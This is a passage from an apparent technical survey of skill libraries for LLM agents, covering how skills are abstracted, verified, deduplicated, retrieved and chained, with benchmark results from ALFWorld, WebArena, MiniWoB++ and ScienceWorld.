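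### How much to abstract

Abstraction means replacing the specific values in a recording with parameters. For the heating skill, this gives "heat {item} with {microwave}", which keeps the words the game requires and changes only the names. The original "heat apple 1 with microwave 1" is too specific, and "warm the item with a suitable appliance" is too vague.

If skills aren't abstract enough, a library fills with near-copies. When Guo and colleagues wrote skills from each trajectory separately, without merging those that shared a structure, they got 43 skills instead of five. The success rate fell from 99.3% to 53.0%, far below the score with no skills. Many skills fitted only the trajectory they came from, and the agent often called the wrong variant.

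*OpenKAGE* requires a skill to run with different arguments. It calls a skill whose code contains fixed coordinates, item names or counts "a memory, not a skill". For written examples, *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* recommends marking which values to replace and which structure to keep.

An overly abstract skill leaves out what the agent needs to act. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the agent only part of each rewritten skill in one run of 134 games. With contracts but no commands, it won 13 games, fewer than the 16 it won with the original prose. With commands but no contracts it won 25, and with both it won 30. Cutting the original prose to the length of the full rewritten skill gave 18 wins, so brevity explains little of the gain. These are small numbers from a single run, but they suggest writing the commands first and the general description second.

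As in SSO, comparing two successful trajectories helps decide what to replace. Values that differ, such as the object's name, become parameters, and the rest should usually stay. If every demonstration used a microwave, replacing "microwave" with "appliance" may lead the agent to try the stove.

Choosing how a skill should identify page elements is harder on the web. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent Skill Induction (ASI), in which an agent writes its own skills as programs. ASI's function for searching a shop takes the id of the search box as an argument, so the agent must find that id on the page before each call. WebXSkill's version stores a description of the search box instead, so the agent supplies only the query, but the program is tied to one site's design.

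### Running an entry before admitting it

The most direct check is to try the skill on a task. In ASI, the agent works through all the WebArena tasks without demonstrations or access to the correct results. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, a second model call writes one or more skills from the trajectory, and the system tests them before the next task.

In one task, the agent had to count reviews that contained the word "satisfied". It clicked "Marketing" and "All Reviews", searched for the word, and sent the answer "2". The model wrote two functions, one for opening the reviews and one for searching them, and rewrote the trajectory to call them. The system then deleted the final message, since replaying it would give the right answer even if both functions were broken. It ran the two calls and let the agent finish the task from there.

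The new skills enter the library only if they pass three tests:

- The model judges that the new run solved the task.
- The run used at least one of the new skills.
- Every call to a skill changed the page.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 32.7% of tasks without skills, 36.3% with an older method that stores unverified text, and 40.4% with ASI. ASI's gain over no skills is 7.7 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 23.5%. ASI added skills on 15.6% of its attempts, about half as often as the older method.

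To find out why programs helped, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues varied the form of the skills on the shopping site:

| Skills | How the agent uses them | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified text | Reads them | 32.6 |
| Verified programs | Reads them | 36.4 |
| Verified programs rewritten as text | Reads them | 39.0 |
| Verified programs | Calls them | 40.1 |

Most of the gain remained when the agent could only read the verified skills, not call them, which suggests that the gain came mainly from their quality. Calling them added about one point. Checking may not explain the whole difference, because the programs were also cleaner. One text skill, for finding gaming accessories, began with a click on a particular category, although most of its steps would have worked for any product.

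ASI's check has two weaknesses. It reruns the task that the skill came from, so a skill that works only there can pass, and it relies on a model's judgement of success. Guo and colleagues avoid the first problem by running each function on tasks they set aside. They check that it runs without errors, reaches the intended state and reduces the number of actions needed. If a function fails, they have the model rewrite it, and they discard it if it still fails.

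A skill that has run successfully once can still fail later. WebXSkill's programs had all run successfully before being added to the library, but only 77% of calls to them succeeded during WebArena tasks. Some failures were harmless. On the shop-management site, many skills ended with a stray click to close a menu, and 80% of the tasks where that click failed still succeeded.

Rerunning also isn't an option on a live shop or any other system the builder can't reset. Chalef and colleagues check entries without running skills, since that would require a test environment and login details for every customer's software. A model has to cite recorded events for each claim in an entry, and code confirms that those events exist. Only attempts that an outside check has confirmed as successful can support a new skill. Scanners reject entries that contain names, passwords, private links, or instructions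 planted in a tool's output.

Stricter rules apply to an entry based on a single attempt. It can't keep any identifiers from the recording or be described as applying beyond the tools and environments in it. Once the entry is in use, the service rates its reliability by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. For a skill that has never failed in n uses, this is about n / (n + 3.84), which gives 44% after three uses and 84% after twenty. Unlike the running total that SSO uses for pruning, this figure falls after every failure.

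### Removing duplicates

A library built from many trajectories will contain the same skill several times. WebXSkill compares each new skill with the existing ones in three stages. It first rejects the new skill if its name exactly matches an existing one. Next, it looks for skills on the same site whose names share most of their words with the new skill's name. Finally, it uses embeddings to find the 20 most similar skills in the whole library and puts them in the prompt of the model that writes the new one.

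The model then adds the new skill, updates an existing one or makes no change. The prompt forbids a new entry if an existing skill achieves the same goal, shares at least 70% of the steps or differs only at the end. The last rule could lead the model to merge skills that ought to stay separate, such as saving a draft and publishing it, so a person should check pairs whose last steps have different effects.

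### Recording limits from failed attempts

Successful trajectories show how to do something, but rarely when not to do it. *When Not to Imitate* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where a stored skill resembled the task but used the wrong tool, and compared the model's raw scores for the wrong tools and the right choice just before it chose. The wrong tools scored 7.31 higher than the right choice without any skills and 10.71 higher with two skills drawn from successful trajectories, so the skills made the mistake more likely.

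Boundary-Aware Skill Memory (BASM) stores seven fields for each skill. The goal, procedure and tools come from successful attempts. The other four fields are conditions for use, signs of risk, actions to avoid and ways to recover, and failed attempts at similar steps provide evidence for the last three. With these fields, the lead of the wrong tools fell to 2.26. Padding the skills to the same length with other text reduced it only to between 5 and 7.

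Lin and colleagues then tested whole tasks in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps by writing code. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | No skills | Skills from successes | With conditions for use | All seven fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 66.1 | 60.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.1 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 54.8 |

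Lin and colleagues report a gain of "up to 23.8%", which is Qwen3-14B's improvement, in percentage points, over having no skills. Compared with skills from successes alone, the four models gained 1.8 to 10.7 points. Adding only the conditions for use helped just one model and made Qwen3-32B worse, so a builder who adds them should also add the risks and remedies.

The extra fields also need support while the agent is working. When Qwen3-8B had these fields in its prompt but got no recovery hint after a failed step, it solved 29.2% of the tasks, slightly fewer than with no skills.

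### The Agent Skills format

Many skills now use a common format, Agent Skills, which Anthropic developed and released as an open standard. Each skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file, which must contain a name, a description and instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

An agent loads a skill in three stages. At the start, it loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches a description, the agent reads that skill's full instructions, and it opens the other files or runs the scripts only if it needs them. A library can therefore be large without filling the prompt.

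In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral industry body, took over the standard. In the foundation's announcement, *Agent Skills*, Jones reports that more than 70 agent platforms support the format and that people have published over a million skills. Jones describes a skill as a way to write down how a team works and what a good result looks like.

Unlike exemplars cut from demonstrations, such packages can include rules and exceptions that no recording contains, and they usually describe a whole workflow instead of one subgoal. According to *From Registry to Repository* (2026), 77% of the skills it examined recommend best practices and half cover failures and recovery. But instructions may lack the exact commands, and they don't prove that anyone has completed the task by following them. An exemplar records an action that someone took in a particular situation and doesn't explain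 what to do in a different one.

The instructions and exemplars can share a folder, with the instructions in SKILL.md and the exemplars in a reference file. A model can write the instructions from trajectories. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) has a prompt for this, with headings for when to use the skill, preconditions, steps, common failures and how to confirm success. Zep keeps a structured record of each skill and generates SKILL.md from it, because a plain text file has no links to evidence and no history of use.

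## Choosing a skill during a task and returning control

During a task, software has to decide which library entries the model receives, and when. It can have a planner list the skills to run in order, let skills call one another, or fetch entries that resemble the current situation and add them to a single agent's prompt. These designs need different numbers of model calls and fail in different ways.

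The apple trajectory has eight actions and three skills (take, heat and place). An agent with a flat prompt, which holds everything for the whole task, needs nine model calls here, eight for the actions and one to end the task.

### A planner that writes a list of skills

HeaP, by Sodhi and colleagues, runs like this:

1. The planner receives the task and the current page, and writes a plan: a list of skills with their arguments.
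2. The program loads the prompt for the first skill on the list.
3. The model receives that prompt, the skill's arguments, the current page and the actions taken so far within the skill. It writes one action, and the program carries it out.
4. Step 3 repeats until the model writes DONE. The program then moves to the next skill on the list.
5. When the list runs out, the program calls the planner again with the page as it now stands. If the planner returns an empty plan, the task is over.

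A task with T actions, k skill uses and r planner calls requires T + k + r model calls, where r is at least 2. The apple task takes 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 calls. Each call's prompt is shorter than a flat prompt because it contains the exemplars for only one skill.

HeaP's weak point is that the planner can't step in until its list of skills runs out. Sodhi and colleagues found that HeaP sometimes clicked a wrong link, landed on a page unlike any in its demonstrations, and couldn't recover. A skill can end only with DONE, so it can't report a failure, and the program starts the next skill on the wrong page. A builder could let skills also end with FAILED and a reason, and have the program call the planner as soon as that happens.

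### Skills that call one another

SteP, the later version of HeaP, has no separate planner. Sodhi and colleagues let any skill call any other, including itself, and the program keeps track with a stack, a list in which only the last entry is active:

⟨π₀ | π₁ | … | πᵢ⟩

The task starts with π₀ alone. At each step the active skill πᵢ does one of these things:

- It acts on the page. The action and the new page join its own history.
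- It calls another skill with an instruction. The new skill goes on the end of the stack with an empty history.
- It stops and returns a value. The program takes it off the stack and adds the value to the history of the skill that called it.

To find every commit (saved code change) a user has made across all repositories, a skill for searching lists goes through the repositories and, at each one, calls a second copy of itself to go through the commits. When the copy returns what it found, the original moves on to the next repository. HeaP's planner would struggle here because the number of repositories may be unknown at the start.

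Each use of a skill requires two calls in addition to those for its actions, one to start the skill and one to return. The apple task takes 8 + 6 + 1 = 15 calls.

Sodhi and colleagues tested SteP on 804 WebArena tasks with GPT-4 Turbo and a library of 14 skills. They compared it with flat prompts made by joining the instructions and examples from all the skills, up to a maximum length.

| Agent | Success rate (%) | Actions per task |
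|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent with a single prompt | 15 | not reported |
| Flat prompt, up to 4,000 tokens | 20 | 6.4 |
| Flat prompt, up to 8,000 tokens | 23 | 7.3 |
| SteP | 36 | 9.2 |

SteP made more model calls than the longer flat prompt but used fewer tokens, averaging 22,700 per solved task compared with 52,000. Its success rate rose most on the forum (30% to 55%) and the shop (30% to 51%), where its skills covered more types of request, and least on the map site and GitLab, at 7 percentage points each.

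The comparison is a little unfair to flat prompts. Fourteen skill prompts of up to 4,000 tokens each could come to 56,000 tokens, so a flat prompt of 8,000 probably left out much of the library. A current model could take in the whole library. However, doubling the flat prompt from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens raised the success rate by only three points, and the rate fell on some kinds of request.

### Fetching entries for a single agent

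With retrieval there is one agent and one history from start to finish:

1. The program computes an embedding of some text that describes the situation.
2. It compares this with the stored embeddings and picks the closest few entries.
3. It adds them to the agent's prompt, and the model writes the next action.
4. It fetches again at the next step, or keeps the same entries until the task ends.

The apple task takes nine calls, the same as with a flat prompt, plus a little computation for embeddings. No skill has to hand control to another. But the program cannot control whether the agent uses an entry, and a poor match gives the model a misleading example.

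Methods for choosing a skill differ mainly in the text they match. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) matches the task description, while *TRAD* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2024) matches a thought that the agent writes about its next step. SSO and SkillGen, whose skills come from the agent's own attempts, match the current state and the last action.

| Method | What it matches | What it adds to the prompt | When it fetches |
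|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | The task description, with the first screen or the website's name | Whole trajectories | Once, at the start |
| SSO | The current state, against the state in which each skill began | Subgoals and instructions | Every step |
| SkillGen | The agent's last action | That action, with the usual ones before and after it | Every step |
| TRAD | The agent's thought about its next step | Single steps with similar thoughts, and their neighbours | Every step |

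### Why similar wording can fetch the wrong procedure

An embedding of the whole task description mixes the object, the place and the procedure, but only the procedure matters for choosing an example. "Heat some apple and put it on countertop" and "cool some apple and put it on countertop" differ by one word, but the first task needs the microwave and the second needs the fridge. Although "heat some egg and put it in garbagecan" looks less like the first task, its middle steps are the ones the agent needs to heat the apple.

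Zhou and colleagues show two such errors on Mind2Web, a collection of tasks that people carried out on real websites. In one, the task was to search a parenting site for good sources of potassium for toddlers, and the right next action was to click the "Toddler" link. Matching on the task description retrieved trajectories about buying puzzles, children's books and organic dog food, apparently because they were also searches, and the agent clicked the wrong element. When TRAD matched on the agent's thought instead, it retrieved steps in which someone clicked a link such as "BABY" or "KIDS" to open a section, and the agent clicked correctly.

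The other task was to look up the pollutants of New York City. Synapse fetched three trajectories, which all seemed relevant because they involved New York. But in two of them the person had picked the city by clicking, and on this site it had to be typed. Zhou and colleagues call such cases "plausible examples".

The error is more likely when the store has nothing close to the task. Zheng and colleagues compared fetched trajectories with a fixed set on Mind2Web, using GPT-3.5. For new tasks on websites already in the store, fetching raised the share of correct steps by 1.4 points. For websites from a new domain, the average distance between the task and the fetched examples rose from 17.0 to 32.9, and the gain shrank to 0.2 points. With CodeLlama-7B, fetching for these websites lowered the share by 0.2 points. A builder could set a maximum distance and leave out any examples beyond it.

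Matching on the state avoids being misled by wording, but many procedures can start from the same state. An agent in the kitchen might need to heat water or fetch a thermometer. SSO handles this by retrieving several skills and letting the agent choose. Nottingham and colleagues tested three subgoals in ScienceWorld and found that adding skills to the prompt raised the share of correct actions for each, with the largest gain from 7% to 37% and the smallest from 30% to 36%. SkillGen matches on the last action, which can be similarly ambiguous, as the "go to fridge" example showed.

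### Matching on a thought

A thought can hold both the situation and the purpose, for example "I have the apple, so now I need to heat it". TRAD needs some preparation to use this. A person writes thoughts for a few demonstration steps, and a model then writes them for the rest, with the demonstrator's action in view. During a task, each step goes as follows:

1. Using whole trajectories fetched by task description, the model writes a thought about what to do next.
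2. The program finds the stored steps with the most similar thoughts, each from a different trajectory.
3. It adds a few steps from before or after each one and marks their order, so that the fetched step is "Step 0" and the one after it "Step 1".
4. It adds the agent's own last few steps, so that the current situation has the same form as the examples.
5. The model writes the action.

This takes two model calls per action, about twice as many as plain retrieval. The thought serves mainly as a search query, so a mistake in it does less damage. In the New York task, the agent's thought was wrong, but the steps retrieved with it showed typing into a box, and the agent did the same.

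On Mind2Web, TRAD outperformed Synapse only when it included the steps neighbouring each match. It got 28.0% of steps right with them and 24.5% without, while Synapse got 26.6%. Steps after the match helped more than steps before it, and the best setting was two after and none before. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the thought already covers the past. For a skill library, these results support storing short stretches of a trajectory rather than isolated actions.

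In ALFWorld with GPT-4, Synapse solved 89.6% of games, Synapse with ReAct-style thoughts 93.8%, and TRAD 96.8%. The difference between the last two is about four of the 134 games. TRAD made a larger difference at an insurance company, where it succeeded on 92.5% of 80 office tasks across four websites, compared with 65% for a ReAct agent.

Ding and colleagues got a much less favourable result for TRAD when they compared SkillGen with TRAD and Synapse. Across three smaller models and three environments, TRAD beat Synapse with three trajectories in only one of nine combinations, and SkillGen beat TRAD in all nine. But they built every baseline on a prompt format without written thoughts, which may have removed the part of TRAD that makes it effective. Weaker models may also write thoughts that are less useful for searching.

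### How many entries to fetch

Ding and colleagues also compared fetching skills at each step with adding every skill for the domain to the prompt. Fetching had a success rate 3.0 points higher in ALFWorld and 5.7 points higher in ScienceWorld. Compared with a prompt that had the golden segment but no skills, fetching raised the success rate by 8.1 and 4.5 points, respectively.

On ScienceWorld, fetching skills oddly gave a larger gain over adding every skill than over adding none. If both figures come from the same model, the agent succeeded slightly less often with every skill than with none, even though its progress rate was 3.6 points higher. The extra skills may have helped the agent start tasks but distracted it from finishing them.

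The number of skills matters too. SkillGen has one setting for how many skills to fetch and another for how many neighbouring actions each skill lists:

- With one skill and one neighbour on each side, Qwen2.5-7B already matched its main ALFWorld result, and GPT-4o-mini solved 34.6% of ScienceWorld tasks.
- With one skill and three neighbours, GPT-4o-mini rose to 40.2% in ScienceWorld.
- With three skills and one neighbour each, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 14.4% of ScienceWorld tasks, against 23.4% in the main results.

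Fetching three skills helped on simpler tasks. On harder tasks, fetching one fully described skill seems better than fetching several briefly described ones.

Careful selection also helped with the longer example. In ALFWorld, Qwen-Turbo scored 17.2 points higher with the golden segment than with a fixed demonstration, and 3.7 points higher than with a full demonstration retrieved for the task.

### How large a piece to use

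A fetched entry often only partly fits the task. In a heating task, for example, the beginning and end of Zep's cooling procedure are useful but the middle is wrong. The agent could follow the whole entry and risk cooling the item, or ignore it and lose the useful steps.

Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLens*, deal with this by storing skills at four levels: policies (which plan suits which task), strategies (whole plans), procedures (sequences of steps) and primitives (single actions). Each entry links to the smaller ones that make it up. If the agent isn't confident of an answer without help, the program fetches similar entries and follows the links to related ones. It adds entries that match very well and drops those that match badly. For each one in between, a model called the verifier chooses an action:

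- Accept: add the entry as it stands.
- Decompose: open it up and judge its parts one at a time.
- Rewrite: have a model adapt it to the task.
- Skip: leave it out.

For the heating task, the verifier could decompose the cooling procedure, accept the steps for finding the item and putting it away, and have the cooling step rewritten. This requires one verifier call for each piece examined and one more for each piece rewritten, before the agent tries the task a second time.

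In ALFWorld, with GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex agent, Yu and colleagues report success rates of 45.00% without skills, 47.14% with each of two other skill systems, and 51.31% with SkillLens. The SkillLens figure is the plain average of its rates on six task types, while the others are shares of all games won. The rates by task type fit a test of 140 games, of which the agent won 63 without skills and 70 (50.0%) with SkillLens. Counted in games, SkillLens gains 5 points over no skills and about 3 points, or four games, over the other skill systems. The 45% rate without skills is far below what GPT-4o has scored in ALFWorld with ReAct prompting, so the test conditions must have been quite different.

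The results were somewhat better on a coding task, finding the place in a program that needs changing to fix a bug. SkillLens raised the accuracy of the first guess from 58.9% to 61.1% for files, from 55.6% to 59.3% for modules, and from 37.4% to 43.7% for functions. When it did not follow the links between skills, accuracy for functions fell to 36.3%, slightly below that of the agent with no skills.

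The clearest benefit of selective rewriting is that it uses fewer tokens. While SkillLens was improving its library, rewriting only the pieces that needed it used 16.4 million tokens, compared with 78.4 million for rewriting each partly matching entry as a whole and 115.5 million for rewriting all of its parts. Accuracy was similar. Whole-entry rewriting was two points better at naming the right function first, while selective rewriting more often had it among the first ten guesses.

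### When a skill stops too early

Planners and stacks both depend on each skill ending at the right moment. If the model writes DONE before it has reached the subgoal, the next skill starts from a false assumption. In the log of such a run, the last observation before DONE doesn't show that the subgoal was reached, and the next skill either fails on its first action or does the missing work itself.

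*StateSkill-Agent* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot making this mistake. A language model directs the task, and a separate control model moves the arm. When the gripper missed an object, the language model continued as if the grasp had succeeded, sending the empty gripper to the destination and opening it there.

To fix this, they split each skill into stages and put a gate after each one. The gate is ordinary code that checks the latest observations and the feedback from the arm. It can keep the agent in the same stage, let it move on, or end the skill and report the outcome. With these gates, the agent detected that it had missed the grasp, tried again, and finished the task.

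On five tasks with a real robot, adding these skills raised the success rate from 75% to 86% with GPT-5.5 and from 60% to 76% with Qwen3.5-9B. The skills also include guidance for each stage, so these gains can't be attributed to the gate alone. In simulation, the full system's advantage over a rival agent design was much larger with the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B (68.4% against 25.8%), than with GPT-5.5 (74.0% against 72.1%).

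In a text environment, the gate can be a few lines of code based on the entry's completion test. When a skill outputs DONE, the program runs the test. If the test fails, the program tells the model and lets the skill continue. This is safer than relying on the model's own account, which was often wrong in SSO.

Written rules are a weaker safeguard. SteP's skill for searching GitLab issues has a rule against stopping before the agent has clicked on the relevant issue, but SteP solved only 20% of tasks asking whether the latest issue on a given subject was closed.

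### When a skill never stops

An agent that can't tell when to give up will repeat itself until it runs out of steps, so the same page or action recurs in its log. On tasks that asked for a notice to be posted in a forum, the longer flat prompt in Sodhi and colleagues' test averaged exactly 20 actions and solved none, which suggests every run hit a limit. SteP solved all of them in 8.8 actions on average. The same happened on tasks that asked for the nearest place on a map, where SteP solved every task in six actions.

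Some of the instructions in SteP's skills address this problem. The skill for searching a customer's orders explains that orders are listed by date, so if the date the agent wants falls between the first and last orders on the page and no order matches, there isn't one and the agent should stop looking. The skill also has the agent write a note after each page, such as "Nothing relevant purchased on September 29, 2022". The notes stay in the history, so the agent can avoid pages it has already checked and add up amounts from several pages. Sodhi and colleagues didn't test these rules separately.

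Two skills can also call each other in an endless loop. Sodhi and colleagues report that this can happen when a skill lacks information it needs and doesn't indicate to its caller what is missing. The log then shows the same call several times with the same arguments. They suggest giving skills a shared record of known information, but haven't tried it. More simply, the program can block a repeated call if neither its arguments nor the page has changed.

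A skill's return value can be ambiguous. In SteP, the skill for finding a forum returns "N/A" when it succeeds, because it has no answer to give. The skill for searching orders returns "N/A" when the user asks for something impossible, such as changing a delivery address. A caller that receives only "N/A" can't distinguish success from an impossible request. Separate values for "done", "impossible" and "missing information" would avoid the confusion.

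### When a skill leaves the wrong state behind

A skill can reach its subgoal and still end in a state that the next skill isn't designed to start from. The first sign in the log is that the next skill's opening action is invalid, or that the skill starts on a page that none of its exemplars show. Either skill may be at fault, so it helps to read the last few steps of the first skill together with the first few steps of the next.

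SteP's skills reduce this risk by specifying where a skill starts and stops. Several descriptions include a starting page, such as "Given you are in a project page", so the caller can go there first. The skill for finding a customer has instructions to stop as soon as the right customer appears and not to go to another page, because the caller needs the page on the screen.

If an earlier search has left a filter on the customer list, a new search can also find nobody, and the agent may conclude that the customer doesn't exist. SteP's skill therefore starts by checking for an old search and clearing it. Each skill in SteP begins with an empty history, so it has no record of the earlier search. Anything a previous skill may have changed has to be visible on the page or included in the caller's instruction.

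## Transfer to new tasks in the same environment

Researchers usually test a skill library on tasks other than the ones its skills came from, and call any improvement transfer. But a task can be new in three ways. Suppose a household library has only the take, heat and place skills from the apple trajectory.

- New instance: the agent has to heat an egg and put it on a countertop in another kitchen. It needs the same skills in the same order, with different objects and places.
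- New combination: the agent has to put two apples in the fridge without heating them. The library has every skill it needs, but no recording shows this sequence.
- Missing skill: the agent has to clean a plate. Nothing in the library shows how to use a sink, so the agent has to work that part out alone.

The main reason to cut demonstrations into pieces is to let an agent combine the pieces in new ways. A whole demonstration can guide an agent through a new instance of the same task, but Verma and colleagues found that it often fails when the sequence of steps changes.

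Most of the published evidence concerns new instances of familiar task types. ALFWorld's test games take place in new rooms but belong to the same six task types as the training games (*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, 2026). *SkillPyramid* (2026) uses 194 "seen" and 211 "unseen" ScienceWorld experiments, drawn from 24 task types. A good score on either test set shows that a library works in new rooms or with new substances. SkillAct's improvement over ReAct on ALFWorld is evidence about those six types only.

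*SkillGLoW* (2026) built its library from a stream of training tasks, then added it unchanged to the prompts for 60 unseen ALFWorld games, raising the success rate from 73.9% to 83.9%. The paper concludes that it has shown transfer only where task categories recur. In a harder test on 30 software bugs, each from a different code repository, the success rate rose from 40.0% to 45.6%, which amounts to fewer than two additional bugs fixed.

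### What HeaP's 39 unseen tasks show

The tasks in MiniWoB++ differ more from one another, so they are a better test of new combinations of skills. Sodhi and colleagues tested HeaP on 45 of them, with 50 random versions of each, using text-davinci-003. HeaP's average success rate was 96%, matching that of an earlier agent trained on 2.4 million demonstrations. Its 21 exemplars came from six tasks, and Sodhi and colleagues write that it solved the other 39 without having seen them. A flat prompt with seven exemplars scored 72%.

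Those 39 tasks fall into three groups. Eighteen were so easy that a flat prompt with instructions but no exemplars solved each of them at least 94% of the time. Nine are variants of the six tasks that supplied exemplars, such as an easier calendar or an inbox with differently worded requests. Only twelve are clearly different tasks. The table gives the average success rate for each group, in percent.

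| Tasks | Number | Flat prompt, no exemplars | Split prompts, no exemplars | Flat prompt, 7 exemplars | HeaP, 21 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied HeaP's exemplars | 6 | 36 | 35 | 57 | 95 |
| Easy without exemplars | 18 | 99 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Variants of the six | 9 | 33 | 19 | 37 | 90 |
| Clearly different | 12 | 43 | 54 | 64 | 95 |
| All | 45 | 62 | 60 | 72 | 96 |

The eighteen easy tasks, such as clicking a link or typing text into a box, provide almost no evidence about the library. The nine variants are close to new instances of the demonstrated tasks. HeaP's claim to transfer therefore depends on the twelve different tasks, where it scored 95% and the flat prompt scored 64%. These tasks include finding a particular word in a text, copying text between boxes and filling in forms whose layout changes. Most of them use a broad skill, filling in text, in a setting that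 the exemplars didn't show.

One of the twelve tasks requires the agent to solve a simple equation. HeaP solved it 74% of the time, compared with 4% for the same prompts without exemplars, even though no exemplar shows algebra. The model presumably knew the algebra already and learned from the exemplars how to enter an answer.

Which group a task belongs to also depends on the model. When Sodhi and colleagues tried GPT-4 on three of the tasks, it solved the equations without help, but splitting and exemplars still improved its results on booking a flight and using a search engine. Many more of the 45 tasks would probably be easy for a current model, which would make the benchmark an even weaker test of a library.

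### Splitting, exemplars, or both?

Without exemplars, splitting the prompt didn't help overall, with the two kinds of prompt scoring 60% and 62%. Nor did it help on the 26 tasks that Sodhi and colleagues class as complex, where both kinds averaged about 36%. Splitting even hurt on some tasks. The split prompts without exemplars failed every attempt at the four email tasks, where the flat prompt succeeded 10% to 40% of the time, and every attempt at entering a date, which the flat prompt always managed.

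HeaP's advantage therefore appeared only when its prompts had exemplars, and that comparison is uneven. HeaP had three times as many exemplars as the flat prompt, from six tasks instead of two. The flat prompt's seven exemplars came from choosing a date and booking a flight, so none showed how to tick a checkbox, switch tabs or handle an email.

Sodhi and colleagues varied the number of exemplars on a subset of the tasks. With up to seven, HeaP did better than a flat prompt with the same number. They attribute this to HeaP's more specific instructions, though instructions alone gave no advantage across the full set of tasks. Beyond seven, the flat prompt no longer fit in the model's short context window, while HeaP could use more exemplars and its success rate kept rising. A current model could fit all 21 exemplars in one flat prompt, so a builder today would need to compare HeaP with that.

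The date tasks give the clearest sign that the form of the exemplars matters as well as their number. With the flat prompt, exemplars raised the success rate on choosing a date from 20% to 94%, but the rate fell from 74% to 62% on the easy version and from 32% to 20% on the medium version. With 50 attempts per task, these drops could be chance, but the exemplars clearly didn't help on those two versions. HeaP had four exemplars for its date skill and solved all three versions every time. Four exemplars for one skill can show several calendar situations, such as having to move to an earlier month.

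### Booking and changing flights

Sodhi and colleagues also tested longer tasks on their mock airline website, where booking a flight takes more than 20 steps. They ran five tasks with 20 random scenarios each and report that HeaP completed more tasks than a flat prompt, made more progress on the rest, and used fewer actions.

HeaP's ten exemplars came from booking a flight and cancelling one. The site supports four other kinds of task. Two of them, searching for a flight and finding a booking, are the first stages of booking and cancelling. The other two require new combinations of skills. To change a passenger's details, the agent has to find the booking and then fill in the passenger form. To change the flights, it has to find the booking, search for new flights and select them. The library contains the skills for both tasks, but neither demonstration shows them in these orders.

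This is the right kind of test for a skill library, but the flat prompt was again at a disadvantage. Its five exemplars all came from cancelling a flight and never showed how to choose a date or a flight, so it lacked several of the skills needed, while HeaP lacked none.

### New variants of the same experiment

Nottingham and colleagues tested SSO in ScienceWorld with GPT-4, on 18 task types and 7 to 10 test variants of each. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give credit for partial success. In the adaptation setting, the agent had five attempts at each test variant and could learn skills between attempts. In the transfer setting, it first learned from ten training variants over 30 episodes and then was tested on the same test variants.

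SSO averaged 83.7 when the agent had practised the task it was tested on (adaptation) and 60.1 when it was tested on a variant it had not practised (transfer). A ReAct agent with no memory averaged 29.6, so the transferred skills roughly doubled the score.

The main comparison was with CLIN, which stores general insights, for example that one action may be necessary for another. CLIN averaged 62.2 with adaptation and 52.7 with transfer. Nottingham and colleagues report a 35% improvement over CLIN, but that figure is for adaptation, and the improvement with transfer is 14%.

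| Task type | ReAct, no memory | SSO, adaptation | SSO, transfer | CLIN, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil a substance | 3.5 | 81.7 | 48.7 | 4.4 |
| Grow a plant | 9.1 | 86.6 | 61.2 | 10.9 |
| Find a plant | 26.7 | 100 | 100 | 59.2 |
| Grow a fruit | 18.6 | 78 | 28.3 | 70.8 |
| Genetics, known plant | 25.7 | 78.5 | 42.5 | 84.5 |
| Genetics, unknown plant | 16.8 | 48.7 | 20.3 | 61.4 |
| Average of all 18 types | 29.6 | 83.7 | 60.1 | 52.7 |

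With transfer, CLIN outscored SSO on seven of the 18 task types, including growing a fruit and both genetics tasks, where it led by more than 40 points. SSO scored higher on the other eleven. Each type had few variants, and Nottingham and colleagues left out error bars because GPT-4 was expensive, so the result for any single type is uncertain. Still, the gaps are wide enough to suggest that some experiments need general rules more than short procedures. A builder could store both, since Nottingham and colleagues regard such methods as complementary.

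This test measures transfer to new instances of the same kind of task. The skills for measuring a melting point came from other melting-point experiments, and the test changed the substance and the layout of the rooms. The results don't show whether skills learned from boiling and finding plants would help with growing a fruit.

### SkillGen against whole demonstrations

Ding and colleagues also tested on new instances. They shuffled the tasks in each environment, divided them into four equal parts, and built a library from three parts to test on the fourth, repeating this until every part had been the test set once. With a random split, each type of task will usually appear in both the tasks used to build the library and the tasks used to test it.

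The earlier table compared SkillGen only with Synapse using three whole trajectories. Ding and colleagues also tested TRAD, Synapse with one trajectory, and Leap, which draws written lessons from mistakes. The next table compares SkillGen with whichever of these did best in each case, giving success rates in percent and the gap as a number of tasks.

| Environment | Model | Best rival | Rival's score | SkillGen | Gap in tasks |
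|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | Qwen2.5-7B | TRAD | 22.4 | 55.2 | 44 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-Turbo | Synapse, three | 47.0 | 53.8 | 9 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-4o-mini | Synapse, three | 17.8 | 29.8 | 16 |
| BabyAI, 112 tasks | Qwen2.5-7B | Synapse, three | 28.6 | 31.2 | 3 |
| BabyAI | Qwen-Turbo | Synapse, one | 45.5 | 45.5 | 0 |
| BabyAI | GPT-4o-mini | Synapse, three | 38.4 | 41.1 | 3 |
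| ScienceWorld, 90 tasks | Qwen2.5-7B | Leap | 11.1 | 23.4 | 11 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen-Turbo | Synapse, three | 10.1 | 11.1 | 1 |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-4o-mini | Synapse, three | 32.4 | 40.2 | 7 |

SkillGen never lost, but it led by three tasks or fewer in four of the nine cases. All three BabyAI results are near-ties. Since Ding and colleagues ran each method once per task, gaps this small could reverse in a second run. The advantage is clearest in ALFWorld, especially for the smallest model.

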